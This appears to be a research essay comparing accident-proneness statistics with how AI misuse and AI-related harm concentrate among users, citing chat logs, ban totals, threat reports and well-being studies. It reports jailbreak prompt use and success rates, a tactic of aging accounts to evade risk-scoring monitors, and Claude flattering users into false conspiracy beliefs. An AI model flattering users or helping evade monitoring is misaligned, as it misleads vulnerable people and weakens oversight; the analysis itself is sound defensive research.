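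In a discussion printed with MacKenzie's paper, M. A. Moran describes large-scale comparisons of this kind by D. C. Weber. Weber had three years of records for 148,000 California drivers, and a negative binomial distribution fitted them extremely well. He then divided the drivers into 2,880 groups by sex, age, marital status, area, convictions and previous accidents. Of the groups with at least 100 observations, 87% fitted the Poisson distribution, as if everyone within a group had the same risk. Much of the variation therefore seems to lie between kinds of drivers that an insurer can identify from a form. However, a hundred drivers have few accidents in three years, so many of these groups would have fitted the Poisson distribution even if their members' risks differed somewhat.

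Tin Tin, Woodward and Ameratunga (2014), in *What Influences the Association between Previous and Future Crashes among Cyclists?*, had better data on exposure. They asked 2,585 New Zealand cyclists about crashes in the previous year and about how much, where and when they rode, then followed them for a median of 4.6 years through insurance, hospital, police and death records. Cyclists who had crashed in the previous year went on to have 146 recorded crashes per 1,000 person-years, compared with 102 for the others, and their estimated risk was 43% higher. Adjusting for riding habits, age and other characteristics reduced that figure to 25%, so these factors explain a good part of the difference, but not all of it.

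One study divided cyclists into five equal groups by how likely they were, given their characteristics, to have crashed before. A previous crash predicted later ones only in the two groups most likely to have had one. In the other three groups, cyclists with and without a previous crash had similar crash rates afterwards.

The later crashes included only those that came to the attention of medical staff or the police. A cyclist who sees a doctor after every fall will therefore have more recorded crashes than one who falls just as often but treats the injuries at home. Previous crashes that had needed medical care predicted later recorded crashes more strongly than those that had not. Tin Tin and colleagues mention greater use of medical services and lasting effects of the more serious injuries as possible reasons.

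Unequal scrutiny can distort AI data far more, because providers often decide whom to watch based on earlier flags. Suppose 10,000 accounts each commit one violation a month, and the routine monitor catches 5% of violations. In January it flags 500 accounts. In February, staff read everything those 500 accounts send and find all 500 of their violations, while the routine monitor finds 475 among the other 9,500 accounts. The flagged accounts are 5% of users but have 51% of February's known violations, even though they behave the same as everyone else.

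To avoid this, the provider can count only the violations that the routine monitor would have caught. In the example, the flagged accounts would then have about 25 of the new total of 500 violations, or 5%, which matches their share of users. Alternatively, reviewers can read a random sample of conversations from both groups without knowing which accounts have been flagged before. If the flagged accounts still have more violations per conversation, closer monitoring doesn't explain the difference.

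### What survives of the idea

Visser and colleagues combined earlier studies of repeated injuries in a meta-analysis. Tin Tin and colleagues report that it found more people with repeated injuries than chance would predict, with a pooled odds ratio of 1.40 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.46). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no excess, so this is strong evidence against everyone having the same injury rate. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, since contagion, exposure and a greater readiness to see a doctor can all raise the number of people with repeated injuries.

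The excess is also modest. Of Ferreira's 7,842 drivers, 836 had two or more accidents, compared with the 691 expected if all drivers had equal accident rates, an odds ratio of about 1.2. The California data contained no large group of chronic repeaters, and an odds ratio of 1.4 can also occur without one.

Af Wåhlberg and Dorn defend accident-proneness using the records of bus drivers, and their argument concerns the low correlations between periods that had persuaded many critics. Most people have no accidents in a short period, so luck dominates the record and even a perfectly stable tendency can produce only a weak correlation. If rates follow the gamma distribution and never change, the expected correlation between two equally long periods is

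r = M / (M + k)

where M is the average number of accidents per person in each period. With Ferreira's estimates, r is 0.06 for single years, 0.15 for three-year periods and 0.37 for ten-year periods. For Webb's pilots, lasting differences large enough to explain the accident counts would give a correlation of 0.11 between odd and even days, and he found 0.107.

A small correlation is therefore poor evidence against lasting differences. Newbold saw this in 1927 and recommended comparing each observed correlation with the highest the data allowed. When she did, nine of the twelve correlations agreed with the theory of constant rates within the margin she set. Still, a correlation can be as high as expected because some people always have more dangerous work. Bus drivers are a good group to study because they do similar jobs and their employer can record their hours, but one driver's routes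 and shifts can still differ from another's for years.

Most researchers seem to take a middle view. *Born to Be a Risky Driver?*, a study of temperament and driving, describes a wide consensus that some people are more liable to accidents than others, for reasons such as personality or attention. It also describes the theory that a few "rotten apples" cause most accidents as widely refuted. Rodgers and Blanchard cite a 1981 summary by J. Connolly, who concluded that some people do have repeated accidents, but that the members of this group mostly keep changing, so removing them would not lower accident rates much.

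### Regression to the mean

The people with the most accidents in one period are partly riskier than average and partly unluckier. The extra risk may continue, but we have no reason to expect the bad luck to. As a group, they will have fewer accidents in the next period even if nobody intervenes. This is called regression to the mean, and we can calculate its size for the negative binomial model.

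If a driver has x accidents in T years, the model replaces the population's gamma distribution of yearly rates (shape k, mean m) with another gamma distribution for that driver. Its mean is

expected yearly rate = (k + x) / (k/m + T)

The model treats a new driver as someone who has already had k accidents in k/m years, and adds the real record to that. In Ferreira's data k is 1.40 and m is 0.0822, so k/m is about 17 years. Six years of real driving are then only 26% of the evidence on a driver (6 out of 23 years), and the rest is the population average. A driver with three accidents in six years has averaged one every two years, but the expected rate is (1.40 + 3) / 23.03 = 0.19 a year, or about one every five years.

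Applied to all 7,842 drivers, the formula gives the following percentages, which are rounded:

| Accidents in six years | Share of drivers | Share of past accidents | Expected rate per year | Expected share of next year's accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 0% | 0.061 | 49% |
| 1 | 24% | 48% | 0.104 | 30% |
| 2 | 8% | 31% | 0.148 | 14% |
| 3 or more | 3% | 21% | 0.21 | 8% |

The 3% of drivers with three or more accidents had about a fifth of all past accidents, but they should have only about 8% of next year's. Their accident rate would still be roughly two and a half times the average, but about four in five of them would have no accident that year. Drivers with clean records should have almost half of next year's accidents, because there are so many of them.

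Real drivers behave much as the formula predicts. Venezian tabulates how many accidents each of the 54,165 California drivers had in 1969–71 and in 1972–74. In the first period, 803 drivers (1.5%) had two or more accidents, and together they had 22% of the total. In the second period, the same drivers had 308 accidents, or 4% of the total. The model, fitted only to the first period, predicts 284. The 87% of drivers with no accidents in the first period had 80% of the accidents in the second.

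Regression to the mean also makes useless interventions look effective. Ferreira's worst 241 drivers had about 138 accidents a year during the six years and should have about 51 in the following year. If the state had sent each of them a warning letter at the end of the sixth year, accidents in the group would have fallen by about 63% even if the letters had no effect. Similarly, an AI provider that warns its most-flagged accounts and then sees fewer flags can't tell from that drop alone whether the warnings worked. To find out, it could warn a randomly chosen half of those accounts and compare the two halves.

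### From accidents to AI

Most of this also applies to unintended AI incidents, because they are similar enough to accidents. They are also rare for any one person, so luck heavily affects a short record. Providers and employers have an advantage over most accident researchers because they can use the number of conversations in the formula instead of the number of years.

Suppose that a company's staff leak something in one conversation out of a hundred on average, and assume that the distribution of their rates has the same shape as in California. Then k/m is 140 conversations. An employee with six leaks in 300 conversations has a raw rate of 2 per hundred and an expected rate of 7.4 / 440, or 1.7 per hundred. Another with two leaks in 20 conversations has a raw rate of 10 per hundred but an expected rate of 3.4 / 160, or 2.1 per hundred. Judged by raw rates, the second employee seems five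 times as careless, but their expected rates differ little so far.

Serious incidents may be too rare to use in this way, so a company might hope to use small ones to identify the people who will have a serious one. The evidence from accidents is mixed. Newbold cites a study of 14,524 dockyard workers in ten trades. In six of the trades, minor accidents correlated at about 0.25 with accidents that kept people off work for at least a day. In the other four, there was hardly any correlation. Adelstein found none among the shunters he studied. Bates and Neyman calculated that selecting people by their minor accidents could in some cases substantially reduce severe ones. But their model, which they rightly called "optimistic", assumed that each person's expected number of minor accidents is a fixed multiple of their expected number of severe ones. Someone who often pastes the wrong paragraph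 into a chatbot may be no more likely than others to let an agent delete a database.

Contagion may also be stronger with AI than in factories. If an employee saves a prompt that contains a customer's details and reuses it every week, that one mistake causes a new incident each time. The employee may be no more careless than anyone else, and the remedy is to delete the prompt.

Deliberate misuse doesn't fit the formula's assumptions. The accident model assumes that each person has accidents independently and at a constant rate. A fraudster may send nothing harmful for two months, produce 200 phishing emails in a week, and stop when the campaign is over. Misusers also have a reason to continue, so they could be much more likely than drivers to recur. The weak recurrence in accident records is therefore no reason to expect misusers to mostly stop by themselves.

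Misusers also react to enforcement. Road authorities have faced a milder form of this problem. According to Haight, the policy of cancelling bad drivers' licences was based on the mistaken assumption that people without a licence would stop driving. Those drivers kept the same name, but when a banned AI user returns under a new one, the logs contain one account that stopped and another with a clean record, so recurrence per account looks low.

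The formula would treat the new account as an average customer and lower its estimated risk with every month without an incident. A patient attacker could exploit this by opening accounts in advance and using them harmlessly until they have a good record. The formula is reasonable for car accidents because drivers don't build up a safe record in order to crash later. To measure how often misusers return, a provider has to link accounts that belong to the same actor, for example by payment details or shared infrastructure, and count events both before and after a ban.

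## What is known about who misuses AI

AI providers have the records needed to measure how concentrated misuse is, but no public study appears to report what share of a provider's harmful requests comes from the 1% or 10% of accounts that send the most of them. The available evidence is less direct and consists of chat logs that users let researchers publish, ban totals, cases that providers selected, and studies of abuse on social networks.

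### Public chat logs

The most useful logs are in *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). Between April 2023 and May 2024, its creators offered free use of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to anyone who let them publish the conversations. Users didn't need an account, so the logs identify them only by a hashed IP address, a code that replaces the internet address of their connection. The dataset contains about a million conversations from 204,736 addresses. Both models are long out of date, so the logs are a historical record and don't show how people misuse AI today.

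Zhao and colleagues counted how often seven prominent jailbreak prompts appear in the logs. A jailbreak is text meant to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse, and many users had copied theirs from the internet. The most common of the seven was used 3,903 times from only 211 addresses, or about 18 times per address. The next was used 2,337 times from 531 addresses. All seven together were used 9,845 times from at most 1,297 addresses, since some addresses may have been used for more than one of the prompts.

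Use of these prompts is far more concentrated than chance would produce. If every address had been equally likely to send them, about 9,600 addresses would have sent at least one. In fact, all of them came from at most 0.6% of addresses. The choice of prompts probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because picking the most prominent ones favours any prompt that a few people sent repeatedly. The counts are also undated, so 18 uses could have happened in one evening or over several months.

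The repeats don't seem to come mainly from users retrying after a refusal. The two prompts that worked least often, in 16% and 38% of uses, also had the fewest uses per address, while the most repeated prompt worked 62% of the time. This fits the idea that misusers return to prompts that work, though with only seven prompts it is weak evidence at most.

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) come closer to measuring how concentrated harmful conversations are among users. They used a language model to sort WildChat's 573,453 English conversations and found that 195,271 (34%) contained requests for fiction. Only 2% of the users who asked for fiction had more than 80% of these conversations. This matters for misuse because 67,744 of the 94,870 English conversations labelled toxic (71%) were fiction.

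Gupta and colleagues don't report how many toxic conversations each user had, but their figures imply that the top 2% of fiction users produced at least 42% of the toxic fiction conversations and at least 30% of all toxic English conversations. The other 98% had at most about 39,000 fiction conversations between them. Even if all of those were toxic, the remaining 28,700 or so toxic fiction conversations must have come from the top 2%.

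The study estimates that there were 10,082 users, which seems to refer to those who asked for fiction. If all of them had produced toxic conversations at the same rate, the top 2% would have had about 4% of the toxic fiction. Their actual share was at least 42%, far more than chance would produce. Heavy use may explain this share, however. The same 2% of users had more than 80% of the fiction conversations, so they would have had more than 80% of the toxic ones if every conversation had been equally likely to turn toxic. Their conversations may have been toxic more often than other users' conversations, or less often.

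"Toxic" is also a poor measure of misuse. A conversation was labeled toxic if either of two automatic tools flagged any message in it, and the tools often disagreed. At least one flagged 10.5% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. Of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, 89% were sexual. The concentration in WildChat therefore mostly reflects erotic stories, and people who write those may behave differently from people who commit fraud or write malware.

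People who share an IP address can look like a single heavy user. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which uses a later and larger version of WildChat, removed 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks. These addresses held 677,000 conversations, an average of 218 each. Someone who uses the chatbot both at home and in a library can also be counted as two users. Gupta and colleagues tried to correct for this by merging addresses in the same state that sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to the 10,082 estimated users.

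More recent public logs are less useful for this purpose. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbots up to October 2025, but it gives the number of users only for Perplexity, an AI search service. OpenAI's tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, about half the rate in WildChat. People are probably more careful in chats they plan to share than in anonymous ones, so neither rate is likely to be typical.

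### What ban totals leave out

Anthropic (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June, more than sixteen times the 690,000 listed for the same months of the previous year in an earlier version of the page, Anthropic (2025). Misuse may not have grown nearly as much. Claude may have gained users, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting violations. The totals may also cover different violations, since the earlier page mentions only the usage policy, while the later one adds the terms of service and the rules on which countries Anthropic serves. People who return under new accounts also inflate the total.

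Even a consistent series of ban totals couldn't show whether a few users account for most misuse. Each banned account normally adds one to the total, whether it sent one forbidden request or a thousand. Neither page breaks down the bans by type of violation or gives the number of accounts in use, which a reader would need to work out what share of users Anthropic bans.

The pages list one type of violation separately, in reports instead of bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to NCMEC, the American clearing house for them. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploaded files against known illegal images, and 2,018 came from a classifier for previously unknown ones. The 2025 page describes only the matching method and lists 613 pieces of content. At least part of the increase therefore came from a new detector, which would have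 found more cases even if nobody's behaviour had changed. The number of people behind the reports is not public, so they could come from thousands of users or a much smaller group.

### Cases that providers chose to publish

Providers say much more about individual misusers in their threat reports. The largest collection is Guru and colleagues' analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. They selected these accounts from a larger group because there was enough detail about what the users had done. The sample probably leans towards sustained activity, since someone who asked once for a malicious script would leave less detail than someone who worked on an attack for weeks.

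Anthropic wrote a summary of each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques from it, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations, or 16.7 per account. That average is very close to the median of 16 different techniques, which suggests that each technique counts once per account however often the user asked for it. The total is therefore almost certainly not a count of harmful events. Malware development, for example, appears for 560 of the 832 accounts, but the data would not distinguish an account that wrote one malicious program from one that wrote two hundred.

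The risk scores also can't show how concentrated the damage was, because they are capped at 100 and average 46.8. The most dangerous actor can score only about twice the average, even though one attacker may steal a thousand times as many records as another.

The risk scores are more useful for identifying what dangerous actors have in common. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement (moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network) had an average score of 56.4. Guru and colleagues found no technique that predicted high risk better. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), and risk profiles were similar whether accounts used the chat interface, the programming interface or coding agents. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled actors used about 16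 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A monitor that looks for unusually busy or expert users could therefore miss many of the most dangerous ones, who are easier to distinguish by what they ask the model to do.

The dangerous accounts in this group are also becoming harder to describe as a small minority. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second six months. Better detection may explain part of the rise.

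Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes the cases as the most notable and novel ones, which "aren't typical misuse". Several show how much damage one operation can do. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, a Russian espionage actor stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, one of its many targets.

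OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows why assigning harm to individual accounts can be misleading. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer behind a romance scam aimed at men in Indonesia. It thinks the scam probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month, but this estimate is based mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify their claims. The operation had separate teams for finding targets and for talking to them, so the average harm per account would be a poor measure of how much each person caused.

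In another case, a single account revealed a very large operation. Its user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. OpenAI banned the account, but the ban probably didn't prevent much harm because most of the operation ran elsewhere.

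The harm from a request also depends on events that the provider can't see in its logs, so two nearly identical requests to ChatGPT can have very different consequences. OpenAI found that some AI-written social media posts from influence operations received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the accounts that published them seemed to matter more than the use of AI.

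Case studies of AI misuse leave out the many misusers who did too little to merit one. The cases show that a few actors can do great harm, but we can't calculate those actors' share of all misuse because nobody has published the total.

### What social networks add

Social networks give outside researchers a public record of who posted what, which AI providers usually don't. In one case of direct AI misuse, beginning in late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to alter photos of real women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses. The New York Times (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and estimates that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. A broader analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images of anyone,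 including children.

*Grok'd*, an analysis by the investigative organisation Centre for Information Resilience, looked at data from 7 January 2026. It attributes "substantive proportions" of the abuse to prolific posters and examines twenty of the accounts that offended most often. But a few such accounts are unlikely to have produced much of the total. For twenty accounts to have made even a tenth of the 1.8 million images, each would have needed to make about 1,000 a day for nine days. The heaviest users may still have produced a large share if there were thousands of them, but monitoring a short list of offenders would have left most of the abuse in place. Changing what Grok could produce would have affected all its users at once.

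Older research on insults and threats between human users seems to disagree about whether a few users post most of them. In *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2023) scored Reddit comments from January 2020 to June 2021 with Perspective, a Google tool that rates how toxic a text is. They called an account abusive if at least one of its comments scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity, and counted all of that account's comments above 0.8 as toxic. They found 929,000 abusive accounts with 14 million toxic comments.

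Their data support at least three different headlines:

- About 3% of Reddit accounts posted all of the toxic comments. This is true by definition, because the researchers counted toxic comments only from accounts they had already classed as abusive.
- About 0.05% of accounts posted at least 11% of the toxic comments. Some 16,000 accounts had 100 or more each, which makes at least 1.6 million in total.
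- The "serial abusers" posted only 3% of the toxic comments, although they were 4.3% of the abusive accounts that the researchers could sort into types.

The last two are compatible because the researchers sorted accounts mainly by the share of their comments that were toxic, not by the number of toxic comments. The typical serial abuser had a toxic share of 18% but only 25 comments in all. The typical "occasional abuser" had a share of 2.4%, but the median number of comments was 521. Occasional abusers made up 71% of the sorted accounts and wrote about 70% of the toxic comments. Banning only the users with the highest shares would remove very little abuse. Banning every abusive account would remove all of the toxic comments in the study, but also a third of everything posted on Reddit.

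*The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (Saveski, Roy and Roy, 2021) concludes that many low to moderately toxic users produced most of the toxicity, which seems to contradict the idea that a few users do most of the harm. The study covered 58.5 million tweets by 4.4 million users in conversations about major news outlets and candidates in the 2018 American midterm elections. It grouped users by their number of toxic tweets and calculated each group's share of the total. The groups in the middle had the largest shares, at 15 to 18% each.

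However, the groups were logarithmic, so each covered a wider range of counts than the one before. This can make highly concentrated activity look evenly spread. Suppose that 900 users post one toxic tweet each, 90 users post ten each, and 10 users post a hundred each. The three groups then have similar totals of 900, 900 and 1,000 toxic tweets, even though the top 1% of users posted 36% of them and the top 10% posted 68%. Saveski and colleagues don't report what share of toxic tweets came from the top users, or how concentrated the tweets would be by chance, so their "moderately toxic" users could still be a small part of the population.

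Different definitions also explain much of the contrast between Twitter and Reddit. Roughly 40% of the Twitter users posted at least one toxic tweet, compared with 3% of Reddit accounts. But Saveski and colleagues looked only at conversations about news and politics, and they counted a tweet as toxic if its general toxicity score was at least about 0.53, a much lower threshold than Kumar and colleagues used. A lower threshold includes more ordinary users, so the same behaviour looks more widespread. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) applied a stricter threshold of 0.8 to another sample of Twitter users and still found that a significant fraction had posted something highly toxic, although a few had posted much more than the rest.

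Networks of AI agents show a similar contrast. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, examined seven million posts and interactions by 32,000 agents on Chirper, a network where all users are AI agents. They found that 31% of the agents had posted something toxic and that moderately toxic agents posted most of the toxic content. Like Saveski and colleagues, they used logarithmic groups, so the result doesn't show how much the top 1% contributed.

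On Moltbook, ten accounts posted 20.5% of the harmful items, partly because they posted so much. *Form Without Function* lists how many harmful items each account posted and what percentage of the account's output they were. These figures imply that the ten accounts posted about 276,000 items in total, or 11% of the items in the analysis. If everyone's posts had been equally likely to be harmful, these accounts would have posted 11% of the harmful items, so heavy posting explains a little over half of their share. The rest is due to their higher rate of harmful posts, about 51% compared with 28% across the network.

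The most prolific of the ten posted 22,447 harmful items, many of them nearly identical. An automatic classifier labeled almost all of the data, so if it mislabeled one template, it probably repeated the mistake thousands of times. Such errors can especially distort a concentration figure that depends on a few automated accounts.

### How strong the evidence is

There is moderate evidence that harmful output is more concentrated than chance would produce. This pattern appears in human and AI-agent networks and in public chat logs, despite different detectors and definitions. But none of these measurements comes from a commercial AI provider's full records, so any specific percentage for ChatGPT or Claude would be a guess. Gupta and colleagues cite research that found heavy users more dominant in WildChat, one of the public chat logs, than in a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's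 Copilot, so WildChat probably overstates concentration on ordinary services.

The evidence that the same users keep misusing AI is weak. Threat reports describe operations that lasted for weeks or months and actors who came back after a ban, but investigators are more likely to notice longer operations. Kumar and colleagues found no change in toxicity over time in 88% of the abusive Reddit accounts that commented every week. This suggests stable behaviour, but the analysis excluded users who left or posted irregularly, and it covered insults rather than fraud or hacking. WildChat's logs contain dates and hashed IP addresses, so researchers could at least check whether the addresses with the most toxic conversations in 2023 also had the most in 2024.

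There is strong evidence that some misusers do far more harm than others. By any reasonable weighting, one intrusion that exposes the data of 200 organisations is worse than a great many rude or sexual messages. We do not know what share of the total harm the most harmful misusers cause, because providers do not publish the number of less serious cases or a common measure of damage.

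## What is known about who has accidents with AI

Research on unintended harm covers people who rarely appear in threat reports, such as lonely users who come to depend on a chatbot and employees who paste confidential text into one. Hardly any of this research counts incidents per person, though some of it seems to show that a small group of users accounts for most of the harm.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

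The closest study is a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) conclude that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of "affective cues", which are signs of emotion in a conversation, such as a user seeking comfort or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. These cues aren't incidents, since a lonely person who finds comfort in a chatbot has not necessarily been harmed.

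The researchers ran 25 automatic classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, producing about 36 million classifications. (OpenAI's public summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), mentions nearly 40 million "interactions", which probably refers to the classifications.) They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample, and some more than twice as often.

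The concentration figures come from about 6,000 power users who had more than 80% of their conversations in English. For each classifier, the researchers ranked these users by the share of their conversations that triggered it. Most users almost never triggered most of the classifiers, for example in less than 1% of their conversations. The classifiers triggered regularly only for the top tenth of users, and for a small number of users they triggered in more than half of their conversations.

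Chance can't plausibly produce differences this large. Someone who has 50 conversations, each with a 5% chance of triggering a classifier, will practically never trigger it in 25 of them. But the study doesn't report what share of all emotional conversations came from the top tenth. It also ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for pet names may be different people from the top tenth for loneliness. And because OpenAI picked the group for heavy voice use, the figures can't be applied to everyone who uses ChatGPT.

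Heavy users also tend to have longer conversations, which are more likely to trigger a classifier. Most of the analysis of the trial described below counted a conversation as emotional if any message in it triggered the classifier. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in a hundred, it will flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message conversations.

Phang and colleagues checked how much this mattered by scoring the trial conversations in a second way. They calculated how likely it was that a random sample of K messages from the conversation would contain at least one that triggered the classifier:

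adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here N is the number of messages, m is the number that triggered the classifier, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Conversations with fewer than K messages keep their original score of 0 or 1. If K is 10, a conversation with one triggering message out of a hundred scores 0.1 instead of 1. The overall pattern stayed similar after this adjustment, but the heaviest users scored relatively lower, so conversation length explained only part of the difference.

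The adjustment covered only the trial. For the 6,000 power users, the classifiers assessed each conversation as a whole, and the published rates are unadjusted. A long conversation still gives a classifier more text that could trigger it, so length may have inflated those rates too.

The study also followed individual users for up to three months. Most power users who were active on at least 14 days had a stable or falling rate of emotional conversations, and a small group had a rising one. This is some evidence that emotional use persists in the same people, although users whom OpenAI selected on an unusually busy day might become less extreme afterwards.

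### A trial with 981 people

The trial used questionnaires to measure outcomes closer to harm: loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (signs of addiction). The researchers recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic.

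The participants who used ChatGPT most reported less contact with other people than at the start, and more dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the required five minutes, so random assignment can't show that heavy use caused these changes. People who began with less social contact also used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09).

The correlation between total use and change in social contact was −0.217, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between participants. If both measures followed a bell curve, the heaviest tenth of users would include roughly 18% of the tenth of participants whose social contact fell most. Monitoring the heaviest users would find nearly twice as many of those people as monitoring a random tenth, but would miss more than four fifths of them. Actual use was much more skewed than a bell curve, so the true percentage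 could be different.

The two parts of the study also gave different results for voice. On the ordinary service, most classifiers triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers decided who used voice, they found no clear evidence that it made conversations more emotional. Phang and colleagues suggest that people looking for emotional contact choose voice. A provider that saw only logs from the ordinary service might wrongly blame the voice feature for a difference between the people who use voice and those who use text.

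### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a different kind of unintended harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call it disempowerment, which happens when a conversation leads the user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They excluded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so their results concern incidents and not misuse.

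The most common severe problem was a potential to distort the user's view of reality, which a classifier found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical case, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their values, for example by sending a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it. These rates are probably too low, because people don't always tell a chatbot what happened afterwards.

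All of these figures count conversations. The researchers did not track people from one conversation to the next, so the study can't show whether a few users had most of the problems. They estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. Those could come from 76,000 people with one conversation each or 7,600 with ten each.

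The study does show which kinds of conversation are riskier. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. At these rates, someone with 125 conversations about relationships would have about ten with such potential. A programmer with 900 conversations about code would have fewer than nine, but would rank far higher by amount of use.

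The rate also rose with signs that the user was vulnerable, such as bereavement, abuse or a mental health crisis, and with signs of dependence on Claude. Some of these circumstances last for years and others pass within months. If many pass quickly, the people at risk will keep changing, much like the drivers in North Carolina whose accident risk varied over time.

Claude's behaviour was also part of the problem. Flattery was the most common way conversations distorted reality. The user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. A provider that relied on complaints to find affected users would probably miss many of them.

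In the rated conversations, problems also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. Possible explanations include new models, users becoming more open, and a change in who gives ratings.

### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for both users and messages. The figures appear to be the latest available. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new safety measures but gives no new estimates of how common these signs are. The last column of the table applies the 2025 percentages to one billion weekly users, a number that ChatGPT has since passed, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

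| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, if the share is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

The groups overlap because some people show more than one sign. The two percentages for suicide also have different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

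These are signs of distress, and most of the distress may have nothing to do with ChatGPT. OpenAI also warns that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases. When a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than ill ones.

The small percentages cover a single week, and, as with Moore's drivers, a short period makes any event look concentrated. They therefore don't show whether the users in crisis are a small, fixed group. If the same people use ChatGPT all year and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning each week, the share for the whole year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if it is the same people every week, to almost 8%, if it is different people each week. OpenAI could settle this by also publishing the yearly share.

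If people who show signs of emotional attachment write as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages contains such a sign (0.03% of messages divided by 0.15% of users). If they write more than average, the proportion is lower. In either case, most of their messages would look ordinary.

Other researchers have noticed that figures like these are hard to compare. According to epocrates (2026), a medical information service, McBain and colleagues recommend standardised reporting in their study of mental health discussions in public AI conversations. They expect it to help researchers monitor changes as models and policies evolve, among other benefits.

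OpenAI's 2025 figures also suggest how much a provider can do without identifying individual users. After OpenAI updated its default model, the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines dropped by an estimated 65% in difficult conversations about mental health and in those about self-harm and suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. OpenAI measured these improvements itself, and a better response doesn't always prevent harm. But the change reached every user of the model, including those who had never shown signs of risk.

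### What workplace telemetry measures

Employers get their concentration figures mainly from telemetry, the records that security software collects about what employees do. Schulze (2026), in *Shadow AI Is a Concentration Problem, and Broad Policy Misses It*, summarises Akamai's report on enterprise AI use as finding that the top 5% of users use AI at 12 times the rate of the rest of staff. The Hacker News' *The Outsized Shadow* (2026) instead compares the top 5% with the bottom 50%.

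The second version is probably closer to the data. An earlier article by The Hacker News (2026) on LayerX's figures, which Akamai used, reports that half of the users had 12 AI conversations or fewer and that the top 5% had at least 144. Dividing 144 by 12 gives exactly 12. If that is where the number comes from, it compares the least active power user with the median user, rather than comparing averages, and leaves out most of the information about the 45% of users in between.

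The two thresholds alone show only that the top 5% of users had at least 9% of all conversations. The real share is probably much higher. If conversations per user follow a lognormal distribution, a common curve for skewed quantities, the top 5% had about 45% of conversations, averaging about 15 times as many per person as other users.

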